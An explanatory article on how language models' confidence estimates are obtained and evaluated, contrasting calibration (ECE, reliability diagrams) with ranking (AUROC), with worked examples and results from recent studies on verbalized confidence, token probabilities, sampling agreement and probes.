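# Calibration and ranking in language models' estimates of their own uncertainty

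## Where a language model's confidence numbers come from

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Researchers therefore want each answer to come with a confidence number, which is the model's estimate of the probability that the answer is correct. These numbers can be good in two separate ways. Calibration is how closely they match observed frequencies, so that answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Ranking is how well they place right answers above wrong ones, regardless of the exact values.

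Take two imaginary models that answer the same ten questions and get the same five right.

| Question | Answer | Model 1's confidence | Model 2's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 2 | right | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 3 | right | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 4 | right | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 6 | right | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 7 | wrong | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.92 | 0.50 |
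| 9 | wrong | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Model 1's confidence numbers are far too high. Ten answers have confidence of 0.90 or above, so at least nine should be right, but only five are. The ranking is nearly perfect, though. The only error is that the wrong answer to question 5 ranks just above the right answer to question 6. The top four answers are all right, so someone who needed only four could use those.

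Model 2 has the opposite problem. It gives all ten of its answers a confidence of 0.50, and half of them are right, so it is well calibrated. But because every answer gets the same confidence, it can't help anyone choose among them. Four answers picked from the ten would include two wrong ones on average.

### Four sources of a number

Researchers have to choose a method for getting confidence numbers from a language model, because its answers don't come with them by default. The choice affects both the size of the numbers and their order.

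The easiest way to get a confidence number from a language model is to ask for one, and researchers call the result verbalized confidence. A typical prompt, from *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), shows the model a question with its proposed answer and requests a score from 0 ("completely unsure") to 100 ("absolutely certain"), which the researchers then divide by 100. Other prompts request the answer and its probability together, or offer phrases instead of numbers, such as the ten in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), which range from "No chance" (0.0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0).

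Asking a model for its confidence works with any chat system, but the numbers cluster on a few values. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had the open model Qwen3-32B classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The model used only eight different confidence values across the whole dataset, and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. Those answers can't be ranked against one another, as with Model 2. In *Rescaling Confidence*, Dai (2026) found that confidence on a 0–20 scale distinguished right answers from wrong ones more efficiently than on the usual 0–100 scale, and that models kept to round numbers even when the scale had unusual end points. A stated 95% therefore depends on both the answer and which numerals the model tends to write.

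*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model forms an assessment of its answer as it finishes writing it, then retrieves that assessment when the rating is due. The researchers studied Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, as it rated its answers to trivia questions. They examined its activations, the internal values that the network computes at each position in the text. When they copied the activations at the line break directly after the answer from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the text stayed the same. Little changed when they stopped the final position, where the rating is produced, from drawing on the question and answer directly. The researchers all work at Google DeepMind, which develops Gemma, but they found that the same position played this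 role in models from two other developers.

The second source is token probabilities. A token is a word or part of a word, and at every step a language model assigns a probability to each token that might come next. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter "B" can serve directly as the confidence in answer B. For longer answers, the token probabilities have to be combined, commonly with a geometric mean, which keeps long answers from scoring low merely for being long. An answer can still score low because its probability is split between different wordings, such as "the FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation". Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this problem in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) by having the model propose an answer and then judge whether it was true. They used the probability of the reply "True" as the confidence and called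 it P(True).

At least in Gemma, token probability explains little of the variation in stated confidence. Six measures of it together accounted for 10% of that variation, while the activations after the answer accounted for 38%.

A token probability is also not a fixed property of an answer, since it depends on all the text that comes before. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four sets of questions. They held each answer and its stated confidence fixed and measured the answer's token probability after different prompts. It averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had actually produced the answer. The ranking of the answers also changed, as measured by AUROC, the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, where 0.5 is chance level. The AUROC of the token probability rose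 from 0.568 after the bare question to 0.757 after the original prompt, while that of the stated confidence stayed at 0.702.

On Kim and Kang's averages, token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does when one reads the probability where the model produced the answer, but not when one reads it after the bare question. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, wrote that studies consistently find token probabilities better at this, but a claim that one source is better means little unless it specifies the prompt.

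Many users cannot see a model's token probabilities or internal states. Merdjanovska and colleagues list OpenAI, Claude and Amazon's Bedrock among the services whose programming interfaces do not return token probabilities. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 ways of estimating confidence, and 16 of them need access to a model's internal states, which in practice restricts them to open models.

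The third source, which needs no such access, is the agreement among answers when the model is asked the same question many times with some randomness in its output. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) defines the confidence in an answer as the share of samples that match it, so 14 matches out of 20 give a confidence of 0.7. With free text, somebody must decide what counts as a match. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) introduces a measure that computes uncertainty over the meanings of the sampled answers instead of their wording. Steyvers and Peters compare this use of agreement to the psychologist Asher Koriat's theory that a person's feeling of certainty comes from how consistently the same candidate answer comes to mind.

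Measuring confidence by agreement among sampled answers takes more computation, because each extra sample is another full answer. The samples can also agree on a wrong answer. A model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it in 20 samples out of 20, which gives a confidence of 1.0.

The last source is a small classifier, usually called a probe, which researchers train on the model's internal activations. They collect many answers, mark each as right or wrong, and train the probe to predict the mark from the activations. This doesn't require changing the language model. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, did this with Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which the company Eternis trained to forecast news events. Some of the researchers work at Eternis. The probe and the model's stated confidence ranked the forecasts about equally well, with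 AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758, but the probe was better calibrated. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for the stated confidence. Forecasts with a stated confidence of 0.93 came true 70% of the time.

This comparison slightly favors the probe, which learned from thousands of marked answers how the model's internal states relate to correctness. The stated confidences had no similar correction. In a separate test on competition mathematics, with another model, the researchers did correct the stated confidences using known results. The stated confidences then had a smaller gap than the probe (0.125 versus 0.143), but the probe still ranked the answers better.

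A classifier of this kind can also pick up less than it appears to. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models, each with a probe on top, to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. On topics absent from the training set, the correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 for the untrained models' stated confidences to 0.73 after training. The trained confidence followed accuracy on questions close to the training material, but on more distant ones it followed how concentrated the model's answers were on a single option, right or wrong. In one medical test, the confidence of Qwen3.5-9B correlated at 0.94 with that concentration and at 0.81 with accuracy, and it was high on many questions where the model reliably picked the same wrong option. In effect, the probe had learned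 to estimate the third source from the model's internal state, and it shared that source's inability to detect consistent errors.

### What the number is about

When a language model says "70 per cent", it can mean the chance that its own answer is correct, as when it names Canberra as the capital of Australia and gives that answer a probability of 0.7. It can also mean the chance of an event, such as rain in Bergen tomorrow, in which case the number is itself the answer. Or it can mean the chance that a range contains an unknown quantity, as when it estimates that the Danube is between 2,700 and 3,000 kilometres long and gives that range a 70% chance of containing the true length.

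The first two are easy to confuse because a forecast about an event can be turned into confidence in an answer. Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.97 in Bergen, 0.50 in Paris and 0.03 in Cairo. Ranked by likelihood of rain, the order is Bergen, Paris, Cairo. If the model has to answer yes or no to whether it will rain in each city, it answers yes for Bergen and no for Cairo, both with a confidence of 0.97, while its confidence in either answer for Paris is 0.50. Ranked by confidence, Bergen and Cairo tie for first and Paris comes last, even though the three rain probabilities haven't changed.

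To rank weather events by likelihood, a model needs information about the weather but not about itself, and a table of rainfall records would do as well. To rank its own answers by how likely they are to be right, it needs some information about itself. Suppose two models answer the same question and only one gets it right. Any event they were asked about is equally likely for both, but the answer belongs high on one model's list and low on the other's. Psychologists call the monitoring of one's own knowledge and thinking metacognition, and ranking one's own answers by reliability is an example.

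Most models get obscure questions wrong, so a model could rank its answers fairly well by how obscure the questions are, without using any information particular to itself. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) argues, based on confidence judgments from 20 models, that models do little more than this.

Ordinal metacognition is the ability to rank one's own answers or estimates by how certain they are, whether or not the stated probabilities are accurate. Model 1's numbers are consistent with this ability, while Model 2's show no sign of it. The definition also covers ranges: a model whose 70% ranges contain the truth only 40% of the time may still make them wider where its estimates are worse. The definition doesn't specify where the order comes from. If only a probe can recover it, the information is somewhere in the network, but the model may not be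 able to use or report it.

The distinction between calibration and ranking is older than language models. In psychologists' studies of people's confidence judgments, calibration corresponds to absolute accuracy, which is whether the level of confidence matches the rate of success, and ranking corresponds to relative accuracy, which is whether confidence is higher on the items a person gets right. Steyvers and Peters call these metacognitive calibration and metacognitive sensitivity.

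In *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie used the older terms, absolute and relative accuracy, to compare people with chatbots. For ten weeks, ChatGPT, Google's Bard and 50 people recruited online picked the winner of every American professional football game and gave each pick a confidence between 50% and 100%. ChatGPT's absolute accuracy was good, with no detectable gap between its confidence and its success rate. Relative accuracy was poor in all three groups. They scored between 0.05 and 0.24 on gamma, a rank correlation that is 0 when confidence is unrelated to success and 1 when the order is perfect. These low scores may reflect the sport as much as the forecasters, since close games are hard for anyone to tell apart. ChatGPT's results were rather like Model 2's. Steyvers and Peters describe a case nearer to Model 1, in which GPT-3.5 was plainly overconfident on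 multiple-choice questions, yet a random right answer had higher confidence than a random wrong one about 78% of the time.

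## What calibration is and how it is measured

A model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if, for every confidence value *c* that it uses, a share *c* of the answers with that value are correct. In symbols:

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

A calibrated model should get 160 of 200 answers right at a confidence of 0.80, and 30 of 50 right at 0.60. Calibration applies to groups of answers, because a single answer at 0.80 is either right or wrong, and neither result shows that 0.80 was the wrong confidence.

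Checking each confidence value separately would take a very large test, since a model may give only two or three answers at a confidence of 0.83. Researchers therefore sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compare the mean confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. A reliability diagram plots one point per bin, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical axis. If the model is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

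The expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here *N* is the number of answers, *M* is the number of bins, *n*ₘ is the number of answers in bin *m*, and accₘ and confₘ are that bin's accuracy and mean confidence. ECE is the average distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its number of answers, and its best possible value is zero.

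Suppose all ten answers in the earlier example go into a single bin. Model 1 has a mean confidence of 0.945 and an accuracy of 0.50, so its ECE is 0.445. The usual ten bins give Model 1 the same ECE, because all its confidences fall in the top bin. Model 2 has a mean confidence and an accuracy of 0.50, so its single-bin ECE is 0.

Any model can get Model 2's perfect result by giving every answer a confidence equal to the model's overall accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes a model that always gives a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are right.

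ECE also ignores direction, so a bin whose mean confidence is 0.2 too high counts the same as one whose mean confidence is 0.2 too low. To see the direction, researchers subtract accuracy from mean confidence over the whole test. A positive difference means overconfidence.

### What moves the number besides the model

Wide bins can hide errors because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin can cancel out. For example, a model might give 50 answers a confidence of 0.9 and get 30 of them right, then give another 50 a confidence of 0.6 and get 45 right. With a single bin, its ECE is 0, because its mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.75. With a separate bin for each confidence value, confidence and accuracy differ by 0.30 in both bins, so the ECE is 0.30.

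Very narrow bins cause a different problem, because a bin may hold only one answer. If the model gave that answer a confidence of 0.70, the bin's gap is 0.30 when the answer is right and 0.70 when it is wrong, even if the model is perfectly calibrated.

That is an extreme case of how small samples inflate ECE. A perfectly calibrated model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.50 will often get four or six of ten questions right instead of five, and its ECE averages 0.12 from chance alone. This falls to 0.04 with 100 questions and 0.013 with 1,000. If a calibrated model's 100 answers are instead spread evenly across ten bins from low to high confidence, each bin has only ten answers and chance produces an ECE of about 0.10. A small ECE on a small test may therefore be mostly due to chance.

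The mix of questions can matter more than either of these. Psychologists have long known that people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which they call the hard-easy effect. One explanation is that as questions get harder, confidence drops much less than accuracy, so overconfidence grows even if nothing else about the person has changed. Language models show the same pattern, so the choice of questions can make the same model look overconfident or underconfident.

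### From the early results to current models

Kadavath and colleagues showed in 2022 that models could express calibrated confidence given a suitable prompt. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 then showed that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model toward outputs that people prefer, had made the model's calibration worse. In 2023 Tian and colleagues found that asking models trained this way for a probability gave better calibration than estimating one from repeated samples. Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that stated confidence was often too high, though more capable models tended to do better.

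*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open models and confirmed that chat training harms calibration, but found that the chat format also matters. Models were up to 26% more confident in an answer when it appeared in their own turn than when the identical answer appeared in the user's turn. Presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for a rating improved calibration by up to 26%, without retraining. Reinforcement learning may also contribute to poor calibration. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, cites two studies in which reinforcement learning worsened calibration further.

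*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test. The researchers preregistered their plan and gave six sets of questions to 11 models from 2024 and the first half of 2025, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On multiple-choice questions, the models gave a probability for each option, and the researchers rescaled the probabilities if they didn't add up to 1. The table shows the published results averaged over the 11 models.

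| Question set | Task | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | science trivia | 96% | 91% | −5 points |
| SAT-EN | reading comprehension | 94% | 82% | −12 points |
| BoolQ | true-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% | +10 points |
| LSAT-AR | logic puzzles from a law school exam | 59% | 84% | +25 points |
| LifeEval | predicting a person's age at death | 53% | 61% | +7 points |
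| HaluEval | judging supplied answers, about half of them false | 52% | 69% | +17 points |

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the other four. Michael and colleagues' main figures are 88% confidence and 79% accuracy, while a plain average of the six rows gives 80% and 73%. Both pairs show overconfidence, but the size of the gap depends on how one weights the questions.

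The averages also hide large differences between models. On the logic puzzles, four models got at least 95% right. One of them, o3, was underconfident, with 97% accuracy and a mean confidence of 82%. Llama 3.1 70B got 38% right with a mean confidence of 90%. This set had only 86 usable questions, but a gap of 50 points is far larger than chance would produce. On HaluEval, Claude Sonnet 4 had a mean confidence of 96% in answers of which 52% were right, while its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had a mean confidence of 60%. The HaluEval prompt told the models that they had written the answers themselves, so the effect that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found may have raised their confidence.

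Comparisons between question sets mix the effects of difficulty and subject, so Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to vary only difficulty. Each question gives a person's sex and current age. The model predicts their age at death, then states the probability that this prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculated the correct probability from American life tables, so they didn't have to wait for individual outcomes. When the prediction had to be within one year, mean confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. Within 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. Confidence rose as the task became easier, but by less than the true probability did.

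The five models sold as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were much better calibrated on LifeEval, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150 for the six others. Some of them may have memorized the life tables. The researchers had another model check the written reasoning, and it found strong signs of specific table values in half of o3's responses and about 70% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The hard-easy effect remained in the responses without such signs, but these three models had only 35 to 45 such responses. Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed almost no signs of using table values and still had an ECE of 0.040, so memorization can't explain the whole advantage.

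These models are now more than a year old. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on 200 private multiple-choice questions covering spatial reasoning, arithmetic, exact words from well-known books and facts that no model could know. GPT-5 at its standard setting had an ECE of 0.067, Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.069 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had 0.086. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, had 0.053. With so few questions, the order of these four is weak evidence of which is best calibrated.

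Larger differences in ECE are easier to trust, such as the drop among Anthropic's mid-sized models from 0.169 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.110 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.096 for Sonnet 4.6. Part of that improvement may come from accuracy, which rose from 58% to about 70% and would have narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy even if confidence had not changed. Newer models are not always better calibrated. Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.344, behind both Gemini 2.5 models. More reasoning made no clear difference to GPT-5, whose ECE was 0.078 at low effort, 0.067 at standard effort and 0.076 at high effort.

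The same models are far less well calibrated on a much harder test, *Humanity's Last Exam*, which Scale Labs made with the Center for AI Safety. It has 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge. Its leaderboard reports root-mean-square calibration error, which is calculated by squaring the gaps, averaging them and taking the square root. Large gaps therefore count for more, and the result is never smaller than the ECE on the same bins. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has an error of 51 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6 has 46. The different formula is unlikely to explain much of the increase from 0.086 and 0.069, or 8.6 and 6.9 points.

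When Scale Labs first published the exam, models got under 10% of the questions right and had calibration errors above 80 points. By autumn 2026 the most accurate model on the leaderboard got 54.8% right, with an error of 39 points. A drop this large could come from higher accuracy alone, with no change in the model's confidence. For example, a model that gives every answer 95% confidence has an error of 90 points when it gets 5% right and 40 points when it gets 55% right.

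The model in second place is better evidence of progress because it gave lower confidence on a hard test. It got 46.5% right with a calibration error of 20 points. Since mean confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the calibration error, its mean confidence was at most 66.5%.

The exam's design also makes models look more overconfident. Contributors' questions went to human reviewers only if several leading models had failed them. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 answers a confidence of 0.9. About 100 will be wrong, and on an exam made up of those 100 questions the model would be 90% confident and never right. Newer models weren't used in the filtering, though they may share some of the older models' mistakes. The exam is good evidence that models don't lower their confidence enough on questions they can't answer, but the calibration errors measured on it don't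 show how well calibrated models are in ordinary use.

### The same answers, measured differently

A model's ECE can change even when the questions and answers stay the same. In the experiment described earlier, Kim and Kang also compared the ECE of the stated confidence with that of the answer's token probability in 20 settings, one for each pairing of a model with a set of questions.

Replacing the bare question with the original prompt that had produced the answer changed the difference between the two ECEs by 0.287 on average. With the bare question, the absolute difference averaged 0.304, so the choice of prompt mattered about as much as the choice between the two kinds of confidence. The 95% interval for the change excluded zero in 19 of the 20 settings. In eight of the 20 settings, changing the prompt reversed which kind of confidence was better calibrated.

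The overall averages do not reflect any of this. The mean ECE of the token probability was 0.309 after the bare question and 0.308 after the original prompt, while that of the stated confidence stayed at 0.433. The token probability's average barely changed because its calibration improved in some settings and worsened in others. Token probabilities were too low in 18 of the 20 settings after the bare question and too high in all 20 after the original prompt.

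Whether token probabilities look better calibrated after the bare question or after the original prompt depends on the model's accuracy. The average probabilities given earlier were about 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the original prompt. If the model gets 30% of its answers right, these averages differ from its accuracy by 0.15 and 0.43, so the bare question looks better. At 65% accuracy they differ by 0.50 and 0.08, so the original prompt looks better. The actual results followed this pattern, with the original prompt giving better calibration in eight of the ten settings with accuracy above 50% and in none of the settings with accuracy below 50%.

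Kim and Kang then changed the prompt one part at a time. Moving the word "Answer:" from the user's turn to the model's turn changed the difference between the ECEs by only 0.031. Replacing the plain question with an instruction to give a short guess changed it by 0.175, although neither prompt asked for confidence. A paper that describes its prompt only as one that doesn't ask for confidence therefore leaves out the wording of the instruction, which had the larger effect here.

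Grading also mattered, but only after the bare question. The researchers normally accepted an answer that contained the reference answer or was contained in it. Requiring an exact match instead changed the difference by 0.181 after the bare question and by 0.005 after the original prompt. Stricter grading lowers accuracy. After the bare question, token probabilities were too low and stated confidences were too high, so the lower accuracy was closer to the token probabilities and further from the stated confidences. After the original prompt, both were too high, so both became worse calibrated and the difference barely changed.

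The formula for ECE made little difference. Three alternative formulas changed the comparison by an average of 0.027 or less, and the better source switched in eight settings with either five or 50 bins. The prompt was a much larger source of error in these data, although binning can mislead in principle.

The effect of the prompt was at least as large in four bigger models, with up to 72 billion parameters. It was about half as large in base models, which have had no chat training. It also shrank when the models chose a lettered option instead of writing an answer. Four of the five models then changed by 0.057 or less, but Qwen3.5-9B changed by 0.343 on one set of questions and 0.148 on another.

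Stated confidence has a similar weakness. In a separate test, Kim and Kang gave the model an answer and had it write only the probability that the answer was correct. On trivia questions with several accepted answers, stated confidence was 0.114 higher on average for the benchmark's main form of the answer than for the first listed alternative, though both were correct. The main form was also closer to what the models usually wrote.

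The study covers open models and short answers, and software graded the answers by comparing text. Closed models and longer answers might behave differently. Still, an ECE for token probabilities is hard to interpret without the full prompt. Kim and Kang ask researchers to report the prompt, the answer they scored, how they combined token probabilities, the grading rule, and the ECE formula and its bins. They also recommend measuring the probability with the same prompt the system will use in practice.

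### Should every evaluation report calibration?

Few developers publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found none, though they say they may have missed isolated cases. They want every benchmark to include a calibration score alongside its main score, and reviewers to treat a missing one as a flaw in the method.

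They argue that this would take little extra work. A calibration score needs a confidence number and a right-or-wrong mark for each answer. Most benchmarks already produce the marks, and evaluators can request the numbers by adding a line to the prompt. Scoring calibration this way works less well for essays or summaries, where many different responses are acceptable and it is unclear what a confidence of 0.8 would refer to.

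They also argue that developers improve what they measure. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing every time raises a model's score. The resulting overconfidence spreads through research because researchers use models to grade other models, write training data and select examples, often without checking whether the models' confidence is reliable.

One of their examples, however, supports measuring ranking, which is whether a model gives its wrong answers lower confidence than its right ones. They compare two models that are each right 90% of the time and prefer the one whose confidence tracks its correctness, because its lower confidence flags its errors. A model can be perfectly calibrated without flagging any errors if it gives every answer a confidence of 0.90 and is right 90% of the time.

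In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with a reward for right answers and a penalty for the squared difference between confidence and correctness. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell during training, but AUROC, which measures ranking, did not rise. The model had mostly moved its answers among a few confidence values until its average confidence matched its accuracy.

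The trained model also lowered its confidence too little on harder problems. Its success rate was 39.1% lower on the harder of two mathematics tests, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. A constant confidence would not have minimized the penalty, so the researchers looked for the cause in the training process. Reinforcement learning can adjust only the confidence values that a model produces, and before training fewer than 5% of the model's responses had a confidence below 0.5. The model was therefore rarely rewarded for giving a wrong answer low confidence, because it rarely did so.

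These results are a reason not to report ECE alone, and Wang and colleagues report it together with AUROC. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment, because it doesn't show whether the confidence values are right. But a leaderboard that reported only ECE would rank Model 2 above Model 1 without showing that Model 2 gives every answer the same confidence.

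## What ranking by confidence is and how it is measured

AUROC, the usual measure of ranking, comes from comparing answers in pairs. Take every possible pair of one right answer and one wrong answer. A pair scores 1 if the right answer has the higher confidence, ½ if the two are equal, and 0 if the wrong answer has the higher confidence. AUROC is the average score:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_R\,n_W}\sum_{i \in R}\,\sum_{j \in W}\Bigl([c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[c_i = c_j]\Bigr)$$

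Here *R* and *W* are the sets of right and wrong answers, *n* with a subscript is the size of each set, and *c* is confidence. A statement in square brackets equals 1 if it is true and 0 otherwise.

In the ten-question example, each model has five right answers and five wrong ones, which makes 25 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Model 1 gives the right answer higher confidence in every pair except one, where its wrong answer to question 5 has a confidence of 0.95 and its right answer to question 6 has 0.94. Its AUROC is therefore 24/25, or 0.96. Model 2 gives both answers the same confidence in all 25 pairs, so its AUROC is 0.50. A score of 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and a score of 0 means the reverse.

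The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". To draw the curve, one accepts the answers above a confidence threshold, then lowers the threshold step by step. Each step gives a point, with the share of wrong answers accepted so far on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical axis. Model 1's curve climbs straight up to 0.8 because its four most confident answers are all right. It then moves 0.2 to the right for question 5, climbs to 1.0 for question 6, and runs flat to the end. The area under the curve is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.96, the same as the pair count.

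The calculation uses only the order of the confidences. If Model 1 had reported 0.10 instead of 0.99, 0.09 instead of 0.98 and so on down to 0.01, the result for every pair would be the same. A pair counts the same whether the right answer's confidence is higher than the wrong one's by 0.01 or by 0.90.

AUROC also doesn't depend directly on how many answers are right. If each of Model 1's wrong answers appeared twice, its accuracy would fall from 50% to 33%, but it would rank 48 of 50 pairs correctly and its AUROC would still be 0.96. *CAGI, the Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation, establishes progress and prospects*, which evaluates software that predicts the effects of genetic variants, calls this a useful property but warns that AUROC doesn't translate directly into clinical decisions.

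Small tests are a problem for ranking too. Five right and five wrong answers can appear in 252 different orders. If confidence had nothing to do with correctness, every order would be equally likely. About one in five (53) score 0.68 or more. Only two score 0.96 or more, so Model 1's result is unlikely to be luck even with ten questions.

### Ranking questions and ranking rival answers

So far each question has had one answer, so the two answers in each pair have been to different questions. Some systems instead sample several answers to the same question and use confidence to choose among them. Ranking answers to the same question is a different task, and a model can succeed at one task and fail at the other.

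*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions and ten sampled answers to each. For the first question, nine answers are right and all ten have a confidence of 1. For the second, one answer is right and all ten have a confidence of 0. Pooling the 20 answers gives 100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 81 pairs, the same confidence in 18 and the lower confidence in one, so the AUROC is 0.90. Within each question, both answers in every pair have the same confidence, so the AUROC is 0.50. The confidence shows which question the model usually answers correctly, but it doesn't help pick the right answer to either.

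A model can also pick the right answer to each question but misrank answers across questions. Suppose it gives the right answer to one question a confidence of 0.9 and the wrong answer 0.8, while on another question it gives the right answer 0.2 and the wrong one 0.1. The pooled AUROC is only 0.75, because the wrong answer at 0.8 has a higher confidence than the right answer at 0.2.

The first example also shows why AUROC depends on the choice of questions. If a test mixes very easy questions with nearly impossible ones, a model can order many pairs by difficulty alone. The same model may score much lower on a test where all the questions are about equally hard.

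Zhou and colleagues measured the two abilities separately. For ranking within a question, they calculated an AUROC for each question that had both right and wrong answers, then averaged them. For ranking across questions, they took pairs of questions that the model answered with different success rates and counted how often the question with the higher success rate also had the higher average confidence. Both measures give half credit for ties and have a chance level of 0.5.

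They tested five open models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. They measured confidence from token probabilities, summarized in four ways and averaged over the whole response. For every model and every summary, the score was higher across questions than within questions. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B was close to chance within questions on all four summaries, though it still ranked the questions better than chance. Gemma 4-E4B, a small Google model, did comparatively well both within and across questions.

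Some of this difference may come from the measures. The score across questions compares averages over many responses, in which random variation largely cancels out, while the score within questions compares single responses. But that wouldn't explain why some models were near chance within questions and others were not.

The text itself is a likely source of noise. Zhou and colleagues found that token probabilities are higher for digits, mathematical symbols and punctuation than for ordinary words, and higher for the later pieces of a long word than for the first. A response can therefore look more certain just because it contains more formulas. However, removing the later pieces of words did not consistently improve the ranking.

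Signs of how hard the question is appear early in a response, while the weaker signs of whether a particular answer is right appear mostly near the end. In four of the five models, the tokens of the final answer separated right from wrong responses better than the reasoning or the summary did.

Zhou and colleagues used this to save computation. They used early certainty to set how many answers to sample, and weighted each answer's vote by its late certainty. This gave 79.54% accuracy, against 78.71% for a plain vote among 256 answers, with 17.6% as many generated tokens. The saving came from the early signal. The benefit of weighting the votes varied from model to model.

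Whether a confidence-weighted vote picks the right answer is a poor guide to how well the confidences rank the answers. In another of their examples, four of five sampled answers give the same wrong result with a confidence of 1 each, and the fifth is right with a confidence of 2. The ranking is perfect, but the wrong result wins the vote by 4 to 2.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee good ranking within a question either. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) sampled 30 answers to each question from nine open models, on four sets of mathematics and reasoning questions. They compared four ways of getting a confidence number, after correcting the overall level of each with a single fitted parameter. To measure ranking, they paired right and wrong answers to the same question and calculated how often the right answer had the higher confidence.

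| Source of confidence | ECE after correction | Right answer ranked higher | Samples saved in a weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Stated, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Probability of the whole response | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The best-calibrated source was the worst at choosing between rival answers. The last column shows how many fewer samples a confidence-weighted vote needed to match a plain vote, and this reduction tracks the ranking score rather than the ECE. Four sources are thin evidence for a general rule, but the result fits the reasoning that a source can be perfectly calibrated without favoring any answer over its rivals, for example by giving every answer to an easy question 0.95 and every answer to a hard one 0.05.

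Taubenfeld and colleagues' formula, as printed, gives no credit for ties, unlike AUROC. A rating of 0 or 1 produces many ties, so under that formula the low score in the first row would partly reflect that the rating has only two possible values.

### Ties

Ties can greatly affect the AUROC of stated confidence, because models use so few different numbers. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and gives a confidence of 95% for 50 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. Of the 1,600 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, 500 are then tied. Even if every other pair is in the right order, the AUROC is only about 0.84.

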